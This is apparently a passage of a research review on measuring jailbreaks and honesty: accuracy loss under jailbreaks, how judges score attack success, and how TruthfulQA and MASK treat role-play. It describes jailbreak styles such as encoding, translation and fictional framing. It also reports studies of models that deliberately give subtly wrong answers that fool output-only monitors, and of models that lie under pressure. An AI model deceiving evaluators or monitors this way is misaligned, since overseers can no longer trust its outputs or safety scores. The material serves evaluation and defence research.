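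When the researchers fine-tuned models on the human-written pages recast as chatbot answers, at most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. When they fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same pages, misalignment reached 10.8%, with only 5% of answers incoherent. So the format or the machine-written style must matter as well as the subject.

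It is less clear how much the villains contribute. At the same training settings, training on new questions and answers based on random pages made 4.0% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 10.4% for the selected pages. For Gemma 2, the figures were 3.8% and 6.3%, so random pages produced more than half of the effect. Vetter and colleagues attribute the larger share to the selected content, which fits Gemma 3's results better than Gemma 2's. They also measured harm rather than accuracy, and the toxic persona in GPT-4o made answers more harmful without making them less accurate.

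## Are jailbroken answers less accurate than ordinary ones?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks give the model a role or set the request in a story, so they might lower accuracy, as some other framings do. If so, an answer that appears to reveal dangerous information may be wrong.

The accuracy of jailbroken answers is hard to check directly. Judging whether instructions for a weapon would work, for example, takes rare expertise, and nobody can safely test them. *The Jailbreak Tax* by Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) adds that a language model used as a judge may lack the knowledge to spot mistakes, and that researchers seldom have a version of the model that never refuses. Without one, they can't tell whether the jailbreak caused a poor answer or the model couldn't have given a better one anyway. Reference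 answers would help, but *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) notes that writing them by hand is slow and hard to scale.

The answer therefore depends largely on what counts as a successful jailbreak. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of standards, from any reply that isn't a refusal to an answer that is correct and complete enough to use. Counting refusals is easy, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

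### Teaching models to refuse harmless questions

Nikolić and colleagues avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 school mathematics problems, some harder competition problems, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the biology part of WMDP, a proxy test for hazardous knowledge. They got Llama 3.1 models to refuse one subject, either with a system prompt or by fine-tuning them on example refusals. The 70-billion-parameter model refused 99.6% of the school problems with the system prompt and 95.5% after fine-tuning. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers against the key.

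For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the refusals Anthropic had already trained into it. Another model rewrote the school problems to mention subjects such as drug trafficking without changing the arithmetic, and Claude refused 92.8% of them. For comparison, they also wrote equally odd but harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions.

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when it answers under a jailbreak:

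jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

The baseline is the original model's accuracy before it was trained to refuse the subject. Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally gets 93.9% of the school problems right. Suppose it still refuses 200 of the 1,000 problems under some jailbreak and gets 600 of the other 800 right. Its jailbroken accuracy is 600/800, or 75%, and the tax is (93.9 − 75) / 93.9, or about 20%. The framing effect on the same figures is −18.9 percentage points. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, the tax would be 36%.

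Leaving out refusals avoids counting them as wrong answers, but it also means the two accuracy figures cover different sets of questions. A jailbreak might work mainly on the easy ones. One of the eight jailbreaks got answers to fewer than a fifth of the biology questions, so its measured drop in accuracy is less certain than the others.

### Losses of up to 92% in 2025

The largest relative loss of accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues found was 92%, on mathematics. On school problems, the most damaging jailbreak for the 70-billion-parameter Llama reduced its accuracy from 93.9% to about 8%, a relative loss of 91%. Other jailbreaks caused almost no loss, and those that worked most often were not consistently the most or least damaging.

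A jailbreak that directly cancelled the refusal instruction restored the model's normal accuracy, so the model had not lost its mathematical ability when it learned to refuse. The smaller Llama also showed no significant change in accuracy on subjects it had not learned to refuse.

In one example, a problem compares the earnings of two workers, paid in kilograms of cargo, after 20 shipments and several raises. The model correctly answered 20 kilograms in a harmless version and refused a version about drug trafficking. Under a jailbreak, it worked through the trafficking version in detail but misapplied the raises and answered 7 kilograms. This was an ordinary error, since the prompt did not require a wrong answer.

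Jailbreaking reduced accuracy about as much in the 405-billion-parameter Llama as in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions. The loss wasn't consistently larger on harder problems either. The most damaging jailbreak removed more than 80% of the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, and at least as large a share on school mathematics.

Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy on the rewritten problems. The researchers had kept only the problems that Claude solved in their unicorn version, to make sure that the rewriting had not broken them. A model that solves a problem once may miss it on another try, so some of this loss could come from ordinary inconsistency.

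All these models are now old. The earlier *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reported that jailbreaks lowered GPT-4o's MMLU scores.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from role-play. The jailbreaks that reduced accuracy most reworded the request, and a role or fictional scene was only one of several things they could add. The researchers gave instructions not to change the question itself, but a rewording can still leave out a number or make the question unclear. The model would then get the original question wrong even if it could do the mathematics.

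### Stronger models lose less

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They used five sets of harmless science questions, mostly biology, and did not teach the models to refuse anything. They asked each question with and without the jailbreak and calculated the loss in accuracy as a share of the model's normal accuracy, much as in the 2025 study. However, they counted refusals as wrong answers, so part of the loss may come from refusals rather than errors.

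On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting lost 7.7% (7.1 points). The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak and then average accuracy across the 28 jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 88.7% → 83.5% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
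| ProtocolQA (laboratory methods) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 67.6% → 64.6% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 70.8% → 62.4% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 85.9% → 70.9% | 92.4% → 87.3% |

Most of the loss at maximum thinking comes from one test, CloningScenarios. Opus 4.6 lost about a quarter of its accuracy on that test, but only 3.5% on average across the other four tests. The CloningScenarios scores are all consistent with a test of just 33 questions, so its figures are rather imprecise.

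A jailbroken strong model can also be more accurate than a weaker model answering normally. On all five tests, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher on average with a jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. When assessing what a jailbroken model could reveal, its remaining accuracy matters more than the percentage it lost.

The losses were larger on questions that require reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning a test needs by comparing the models' accuracy when they answered immediately with their best accuracy when they could reason first. Reasoning added 1 point on WMDP, which mostly tests recall, and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Across the models, the average loss was 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

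Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complicated prompt uses capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small slips then build up over several steps, but they did not test this. They call the pattern only suggestive, because there are just five tests, which also differ in other ways, such as question length. At maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 lost slightly less accuracy on GPQA Diamond than on the virology test, which requires much less reasoning. The model may have had enough capacity for both the prompt and the problem.

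These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that larger models do no better, but much of the difference may come from the jailbreaks each study used. The 2026 study used fixed templates and didn't have another model rewrite the questions, so it left out the type of jailbreak that reduced accuracy the most in 2025. A more capable model can get better at finding a question inside a complicated prompt, but it can't recover a detail that the rewriting removed. The 2026 results therefore don't show that current models would withstand the jailbreaks that reduced Llama's accuracy by 91%.

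### Playing a role or reading scrambled text?

Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 put the question into some kind of code. A model that can't decode the question may answer it wrongly even if it could answer the same biology question in plain text. These decoding failures account for most of the average loss in accuracy, and they have little to do with role-play.

Zhu and colleagues examined answers to GPQA Diamond from three of the models and found that decoding success correlated closely with accuracy (0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar difficulties with harmless text, decoding some simple codes but struggling with medium and hard ones. Zhu and colleagues also cite work in which models translated a code accurately but reasoned badly when they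 had to write their reasoning in it.

The other nine jailbreaks, which include role-play, reduced accuracy much less. Haiku 4.5 still lost a good deal, but Zhu and colleagues report single-digit losses from Sonnet 4 onward. At least one of the nine is an exception, since they elsewhere report that it caused losses of 10–14% on newer models. Sonnet 4 lost about 24% on average across all 28 jailbreaks, so even if it lost 9% on each of these nine, it must have lost more than 30% on average on the encoded ones.

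These results don't isolate the effect of a persona on accuracy. The paper's catalogue lists a persona change in only two of the nine unencoded jailbreaks, and one of those two is the exception that reduced accuracy by 10–14%. Five of the encoded jailbreaks also include a persona, so their accuracy losses combine the effects of persona and encoding.

The length of a jailbreak could also affect accuracy. Models lost more accuracy when a jailbreak added more text to the question, and this held among the unencoded jailbreaks too (a rank correlation of 0.72, from nine cases). Hu and colleagues found that long expert personas lowered accuracy more than short ones. A long story might therefore lower accuracy because of its length, whether or not the model is playing a role.

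To separate these effects, researchers could ask the same questions plainly, in a story, in code, and in a coded story. They would also need a control passage of the same length with no story or role. One small experiment comes close to isolating the scenario's effect. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on 20 harmless chemistry tasks with a jailbreak prompt than with a nearly identical prompt that left out the scenario. With so few tasks, the improvement could be chance, but there was no sign of a large loss.

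### How far the low figures can be trusted

Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question, such as requesting an immediate answer, asking for an explanation first, or telling the model to be an expert. For each jailbreak and test, they report only the highest accuracy that any of the ten achieved. They did the same for the baseline, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the results apply to someone who has already found the best approach. No approach was best in more than about 20% of cases, and using a single one would have lowered the jailbroken scores by several points for most jailbreaks. A person who asks once, with no answer key, should expect lower accuracy than the reported averages.

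Multiple-choice questions also understate the loss of accuracy, because a model that has understood nothing can still guess correctly. On WMDP, which has four options per question, guessing scores 25% on average. Haiku 4.5's fall from 82.2% to 55.1% is a 33% loss by the usual formula, but a 47% loss when measured only on accuracy above guessing. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the same correction raises the loss on WMDP only from 2.3% to 3.2%. In some versions of the test, the model also saw the answer options in plain text even when the question was in code, which could have helped it work out what the question was about.

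The questions were harmless, and Zhu and colleagues assume that accuracy losses would be similar for harmful ones. That may not be true if a model withholds information on a dangerous subject without openly refusing. Testing for this requires a model that objects to the question, as the models in the 2025 experiment did.

The study also covers only Claude models. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its normal performance in biology, chemistry and coding, which suggests the result is not limited to Claude. They don't give the scores, so the sizes of the losses can't be compared.

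Jailbreaks may lower performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other copies of itself. It scored an average of 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks lowered this by an average of 40%. The losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, and the largest came from a jailbreak that did not use a code. On the multiple-choice tests, they put the same model's losses at 8–15%.

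The researchers had to adapt the jailbreaks from single questions to these longer tasks, and in at least one case they think the added text displaced the model's instructions rather than making the model less capable. Someone who adapted the jailbreaks better might see a smaller drop in performance. Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to count on jailbreaks making its answers much worse.

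## Can harm scores tell a correct answer from a plausible one?

Most jailbreak research uses harmful requests, which have no answer key. It reports an attack success rate, the share of requests for which the jailbreak worked, usually as judged by a program or another language model. If the judge can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one, a jailbreak that produces wrong answers may look as dangerous as one that extracts real information.

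### Counting replies that don't refuse

In early studies, researchers searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted a success if they found none. As Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, this method is easy to run and reproduce, but a reply can avoid those phrases without containing anything useful. Others reused classifiers built to detect toxic language, which can miss a harmful answer in neutral language and flag an abusive reply that doesn't answer the request.

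*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a jailbreak's measured success depends on the scoring method. The researchers tested eight jailbreaks on three open models, using the same 50 harmful requests for each model. One jailbreak translated the requests into languages for which models have little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when replies were checked for refusal phrases, but in only 4 (2.7%) when another model, Qwen3-30B, scored them for quality. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English.

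Another of the eight jailbreaks, which used a science-fiction scenario, had a success rate of 66% when measured by refusal phrases, 37.3% by the Qwen3 scores and zero by a classifier trained on human preferences. The classifier gave the translation jailbreak 62.7%, so it was not simply stricter than the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it may score narrative text differently. A claim that fictional framing gets past a model's safeguards therefore means little unless it specifies how success was scored.

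*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* raised the problem of empty answers in 2024. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, and had printed the beginning of one alarming reply. The StrongREJECT team repeated the request that produced it and read the full replies. The replies gave only general steps, which were to make a plan, gather materials and test the result, without any detail that would help.

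### What the StrongREJECT formula rewards

The team's alternative was to have a judge model rate the quality of each reply. The judge records whether the reply refuses (1 for yes, 0 for no), then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, and combined:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

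The table applies the formula to some invented ratings.

| Reply | Specific | Convincing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | any | any | 0 |
| Correct but vague | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Correct and detailed | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| False, detailed and fluent | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| False and detailed, but unconvincing to the judge | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The formula has no term for correctness, so a fluent but false answer can get the maximum score and rank above a correct but vague one. A detailed answer can score 0.5 even if the judge finds it completely unconvincing. Nguyen and colleagues count only scores above 0.5 as successes, but some other researchers count any score above 0.25.

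A judge that knows the subject can do better than this. Its instructions are to note any errors before scoring and to treat a reply with no helpful specifics as a refusal, but also to "err on the side of giving higher scores" when unsure. The team started with ten possible qualities, which included "useful" and "consistent" but not accuracy, and kept the two that best predicted their own scores on a small set of prompts.

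StrongREJECT was still a large improvement. The team compared its scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases gave scores that averaged 0.484 above the human ratings, while StrongREJECT's scores averaged only 0.012 above them. HarmBench, a classifier trained to recognise harmful behaviour, did about as well as StrongREJECT.

But plausible errors may also have fooled the human raters. The five raters worked until a $2,500 budget ran out, or about 37 cents per rating if all five rated every reply. The team had chosen requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, but at that rate of pay the raters probably had little time to look anything up. Their ratings are good evidence that StrongREJECT detects empty answers, but weaker evidence that it detects false ones.

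The same limitation applies to Mu's more recent comparison of six scoring methods on two sets of human-labelled replies. StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of replies in one set and 93.0% in the other. JADES, a newer method that splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did slightly better, at 92.3% and 95.2%. JailbreakBench, which asks a model for one overall verdict, did worse. In the set with no refusals, people agreed with only 64.7% of the replies it counted as successes. Breaking the judgement into parts therefore seems to help, although JADES had some advantage because its developers also created one of the sets.

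StrongREJECT suggests that reported and real success differ because jailbreaks damage a model's abilities. It tested this by applying 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that any difference in scores had to come from something other than willingness to answer. It also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower performance the most.

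Only the second test measured correctness, because the first used StrongREJECT to score Dolphin's answers. Both tests used models that are now old, and later studies of the jailbreak tax measured the loss of accuracy in more detail.

### Wrong by accident and wrong on purpose

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, went further and treated false answers to harmful requests as false alarms. Their benchmark, BabyBLUE, covers replies that contradict the request, go off topic, get the facts wrong or make no sense. HarmBench and a second model first classify each reply as harmful or not. Those classified as harmful are then checked for coherence and for relevance to any context in the request. A final stage tests whether the content would work.

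BabyBLUE's last stage depends on the type of request. For code, it runs the program in an isolated environment. For chemistry or biology questions, a model compares the reply with reference answers from experts. In one example, a reply gave a precise figure for a chemical procedure, and two older methods counted it as a success. BabyBLUE rejected it because the expert reference gave a very different figure. StrongREJECT's formula would probably have given the reply a higher score for being precise.

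BabyBLUE is weaker when a request has no expert reference, because the judge model then checks the reply against its own knowledge. The judge may accept a mistake that it would have made itself, as models did with the invented concepts in the shared-imagination experiment.

Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026; first released in 2025) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some advanced models deliberately answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors or would do no harm in practice. The models did this even when they had other options, such as refusing. More capable models were better at producing these answers, but the tendency to do so varied unpredictably between models in the same family, and the researchers found no clear cause.

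A model can in effect refuse a question by giving a wrong answer that looks compliant. An ordinary accuracy test would record that answer as an error, although the model may well be able to give the correct one. Jailbreak tests on harmless questions can't detect this kind of refusal.

The deliberately wrong answers fooled every monitor the team tested that reads only a model's output. Probes of the model's activations detected them reliably, including on questions where the researchers could verify the answers. But outside researchers can't use probes without access to the model's activations. The choice of training examples probably matters too, as it did when Ying and colleagues had a model pretend to be dishonest.

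Automated judges can even give high harm scores to answers that no person would believe. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had an uncensored model write useless replies designed to look harmful. In an example from the team's conference slides, a reply to a request for help with hate mail recommends invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays and says to post the letter to the wind. StrongREJECT, HarmBench and two other judges all labelled it harmful, while people did not. These replies show that a list of confident steps can be enough to get a high score, but because they were written to fool weak judges, they don't show how often judges make this mistake with ordinary jailbreaks.

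### Checking the steps against sources

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, from September 2026, introduces a method called SEAV, which looks for outside evidence instead of relying on a judge's impression. It is meant to measure operational validity, or whether an answer is correct, complete and ordered well enough to work in practice. SEAV has four stages:

1. A model copies the steps out of the reply and decides whether they form a sequence, an unordered list or a single block, such as a computer program.
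2. It searches the web for evidence on each step and judges whether the step is correct and relevant to the request.
3. If the steps form a sequence, it receives them in shuffled order and works out which must come before which. It then checks the original order against these requirements.
4. It scores the whole reply from 0 to 1 according to whether someone could follow it successfully. A score above 0.25 counts as a success.

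The instructions allow a very low final score even when most steps are correct, because one wrong step can make the whole procedure useless.

To test whether SEAV catches false answers, the researchers took 154 replies from the study by Panfilov and colleagues. Models wrote these replies after choosing, from several options, to answer a harmful request dishonestly. The table shows how many of the replies each method labelled as successful jailbreaks. All methods used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge model.

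| Scoring method | Labelled successful |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% |
| JADES with added fact-checking | 81.8% |
| JADES | 79.2% |
| One overall verdict | 57.8% |
| One overall verdict, with web search | 57.1% |
| SEAV | 42.2% |

StrongREJECT and JADES, the two methods that agreed best with people in Mu's comparison, did much worse here than simply asking for a verdict. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to detailed answers, and deliberately wrong answers seem to be very detailed. In a follow-up check, a model rated 85.7% of them as sufficiently detailed, compared with 44.6% of replies in a human-labeled set.

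Web access made almost no difference to the overall verdict, and fact-checking did not help JADES. SEAV's better result may therefore come from checking each step separately, or from its strict rule that the judge should lean towards treating a claim as false when the search finds no support.

Nobody verified the 154 replies individually. A reply meant to be dishonest may contain only a trivial mistake, or none at all. Some of the 65 replies that SEAV labelled successful could therefore be usable, so 42.2% is not a reliable error rate. But it is hard to believe that nearly all of the replies were usable, as StrongREJECT's result would imply.

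The judge model also had a large effect. With GLM-5 in place of Gemini, SEAV labelled only 18.2% of the replies successful, a drop of about 24 points. That is larger than the 15-point gap between SEAV and the best other method. The other methods were tested only with Gemini, so a different judge might have improved them as well.

A method could also do well on this test by rejecting everything. To rule this out, the researchers ran SEAV on 262 replies that people had labelled as clear successes or failures. It agreed with 91.6% of the labels, close to StrongREJECT's 92.0%, and found 97.4% of the successes. SEAV is therefore not just stricter, although, as usual, the human raters may have missed factual errors.

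SEAV was also much better at detecting steps in the wrong order. The researchers reordered the steps of 137 how-to procedures so that the procedures would no longer work. Of the procedures each method had first labelled successful, StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5% and SEAV on 61.0%. When the new order still worked, SEAV wrongly changed its verdict on 9.6%.

### Rescoring earlier successes

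The researchers then applied SEAV to step-by-step replies that four existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks.

| Dataset | Source of the original label | Earlier successes | Rejected by SEAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | Human annotation | 77 | 0% |
| JailbreakBench | Three people, unanimously | 51 | 51.0% |
| GPTFuzz | A GPT-3.5 classifier | 68 | 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | The dataset's labels for compliance and harm | 49 | 34.7% |

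Across all four, SEAV rejected 58 of 245 replies, or about 24%. The researchers conclude that existing benchmarks may overstate how much useful information jailbreaks extract. That seems likely, but the 24% only shows how often SEAV's verdicts differed from the earlier labels, and nobody independently checked which were correct.

The JailbreakBench result is particularly hard to interpret because SEAV rejected half of the replies that three people had unanimously called successes. The people may have missed errors that a web search exposed. They may also have been judging something else, such as whether the model had done what it was asked.

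Human checks of SEAV do not settle this question. Three annotators reviewed its output on 63 replies, and a majority approved the final score on 62 of them. But they judged whether the score followed from the evidence SEAV had collected, and did not review the stage that checks the facts. If a search had returned a bad source, they could have approved a score based on it.

The rule about missing evidence could also cause SEAV to miss some of the most serious leaks. If an accurate answer contains information that is hard to find online, few search results would support it, so SEAV might score it as false. Yet that answer would help a malicious user more than one copied from a popular website. SEAV also sometimes passes instructions as vague as "tighten until secure", because it mainly checks what a reply contains and may not detect omissions.

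SEAV is also expensive. Its experiments cost about $200 for 1,000 replies, while the StrongREJECT team could score 3,756 replies, from a dozen jailbreaks on each of its 313 requests, for less than a dollar. Researchers could save money by using a cheaper judge first and SEAV only on the doubtful or most serious cases, but the SEAV team has not tested this.

### When a wrong answer still matters

A score based only on correctness would miss some real problems. If a developer trains a model to refuse a request and it answers anyway, the safeguard has failed, whether or not the answer is right. The next attempt may produce a better one. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one:

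P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt and K is the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each of their 50 requests 100 times, without any jailbreak. It gave a successful answer to half of them by the StrongREJECT criteria.

Some of those successes may be scoring mistakes, because repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of replies has about a 63% chance of wrongly accepting at least one in 100. A user who doesn't know the answer may also be unable to pick the one correct reply out of 100. But an expert who needs only a missing detail could probably find it, and could also repair a reply that is mostly right. SEAV scores each reply alone, so its scores would not account for somebody combining correct parts from several.

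Some kinds of harm also depend little on accuracy. A threatening letter frightens its recipient whether or not its claims are true, and disinformation is harmful because it is false. For these requests, StrongREJECT's rating of how convincing a reply is may be a better measure than a fact-check. At least 100 of its 313 requests fall under hate and harassment or disinformation. Similarly, BabyBLUE checks whether harassment text is actually abusive, because a model may appear to comply and then write something that criticises the harasser.

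Wrong instructions for handling a toxic or flammable substance may be useless for the user's purpose and still be more dangerous than correct ones to the user and anyone nearby. SEAV would give them a low score because they don't achieve the stated aim, which would mislead a developer worried about accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

The SEAV researchers accept much of this. They describe their method as an addition to refusal tests and say that for some requests, such as threats against identifiable people, any answer should count as a failure. HarmBench already works roughly this way, since it counts an apparent attempt at the harmful behaviour even if the content is wrong.

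### Reporting refusal failures and usable answers separately

Much of the disagreement goes away if researchers report both the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse and the share of those answers that would work.

| | Requests answered | Share of answers that would work | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Model B | 40 | 50% | 20 |

Counting refusals makes model A look ten times worse than model B, while counting usable answers makes them look equal. With both figures, a developer can see that A's safeguards fail often but its answers are usually poor, perhaps because it lacks the knowledge or falsifies its answers. If a more capable successor answered as many requests as A and half of its answers worked, it would give 200 usable answers. Model B rarely fails to refuse, but when it does, its answer is much more likely to be usable.

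Some recent work already separates the two. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one judge prompt to identify complete refusals and another to identify replies whose content meaningfully advances the harmful aim. A reply that agrees to help but supplies nothing useful fits neither category. The second prompt still relies on a model's reading of the text, so a plausible falsehood could pass. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* sorts replies into five groups (refused, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful), which separates false answers from empty ones.

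Researchers should also name the judge model and the cut-off score for the second figure, and have experts check a sample of the answers. They can leave this figure out for threats and harassment, where checking whether the text is really abusive is more useful than checking whether it is true.

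## How should truthfulness tests treat a model that is playing a role?

Like jailbreak tests, truthfulness tests can conflate in-character falsehoods, abstentions and ordinary errors in a single score. TruthfulQA and MASK, two widely used tests, differ in how they treat these three outcomes.

### TruthfulQA scores the literal truth

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. They count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world. A claim that holds only within a belief system, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", counts as false, so the Ptolemaic astronomer's claim about the Sun would too.

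A speaker can still mention such a claim by saying where it comes from. One person in the study answered that the ugly duckling becomes a swan in Hans Christian Andersen's tale, and the researchers counted this as true. Their automatic judge, a fine-tuned GPT-3, marked it false. A judge that makes this mistake would also penalise a model for correctly reporting what Ptolemy believed.

"I have no comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. A model could therefore get a perfect truthfulness score by never answering, so Lin and colleagues also score whether each answer is informative.

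The prompt gives the model its role in the test. The table shows results for the largest version of GPT-3, a 2020 base model that continued whatever text it received.

| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample trivia answers (the default) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| A careful professor | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| A conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

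The professor's share of true answers was 37.7 points higher than the default's, but its share of answers that were both true and informative was only 3.2 points higher. The other 34.5 points came from answers that avoided falsehood but gave little information, such as "I have no comment". The professor prompt included an instruction to give exactly that answer unless completely certain, so the gain probably came more from this instruction than from the role.

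The conspiracy theorist prompt contained only three sample answers in the character's voice, with no instructions. Given this prompt and asked what conditions aspartame causes, GPT-3 listed cancer, diabetes and autism, among others. This answer is false but in character, and TruthfulQA scores it like any other false answer.

The default score is also low partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They selected 437 of them by discarding any that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly with the default prompt, which left the model little room to do worse in a role. On the other 380 questions, the conspiracy theorist prompt lowered the average truth score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.127, compared with 0.084 on the full set. A test made of questions that a model already gets wrong will understate how much a role can reduce its truthfulness.

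### MASK compares statements with beliefs

A false answer on TruthfulQA may come from ignorance or from a model that knows better. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to separate the two. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where it has a reason to say something false. Its reply gives the statement, S.
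2. The researchers ask about the same proposition three times under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", with no pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they give the belief, B.
3. A judge model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares S with B, and B with the truth, T.

A model is honest if its statement matches its belief, lies if the two differ, and is accurate if its belief matches the truth. In an example where the true poverty rate was 11.4%, a model that believes it was 9% and says so under pressure is honest but inaccurate. A model that believes it was 11.4% but says 4% is lying, even though its belief is accurate.

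If a test doesn't separate honesty from accuracy, a model could look more honest just because it knows more. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also to lie more (a rank correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty).

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasive replies and missing beliefs raise it as much as honest answers do. A model can therefore score higher than another while giving fewer honest answers. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of examples and scored 86.9%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and scored 73.4%. But Claude gave an explicitly honest answer in 47.6% of examples, compared with 13.9% for Llama. The negative correlation between computing power and honesty became weaker when Ren and colleagues left out examples where a model had no consistent belief.

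The term "honesty score" can also be ambiguous. Llama 3.3 70B gave explicitly honest answers in 24.7% of the original examples and avoided lying in 55.1%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same model's fraction of honest answers as 53.6%, which probably includes evasive replies because it is so close to 55.1%.

The original scores are from early 2025, and newer models can do better. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports high MASK scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. In the same study, 12 models played the imposter in a social deception game, and these two won about as often as average. A model that resists lying under pressure may still lie competently when a game requires it, though the study presents this comparison only as exploratory.

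### Does a role turn a false answer into a lie?

MASK defines lying as requiring that the speaker want the listener to believe the false statement. The test does not check for this intention, but assumes it is present when the situation is realistic. Ren and colleagues therefore left out obvious role-play and fiction, such as a request to say that the Moon is made of cheese.

Many of the remaining prompts still assign a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses one in which the model is a secret service agent who has kept quiet about an incident at a secure facility. The President asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, in a reply that included stage directions such as "I snap to attention". MASK would label this a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was trying to deceive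 anyone, because it seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction exercise, and an author who writes a liar's dialogue is not lying to the reader.

They also asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK's system prompts in real use. The larger, newer models found most of the prompts unconvincing. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions may have raised the suspicion, so these answers do not show what the model assumed while playing the agent.

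A role prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Gemini kept identifying itself as Qwen, another company's model, under ordinary questioning when its system prompt stated that it was Qwen. When it was instead instructed to *pretend* to be Qwen, it dropped the role once told to stop. Smith and colleagues suggest that the plain statement had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" is false but honest. An instruction to pretend made a similar difference when Slocum and colleagues trained models on false claims.

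Whether the astronomer lies therefore depends on the standard.

| Standard | "The Sun circles the Earth", said by the astronomer |
|---|---|
| Literal truth (TruthfulQA) | False |
| Belief under a neutral prompt, plus intent to mislead (MASK) | Contradicts the belief, but such obvious role-play does not belong in the test |
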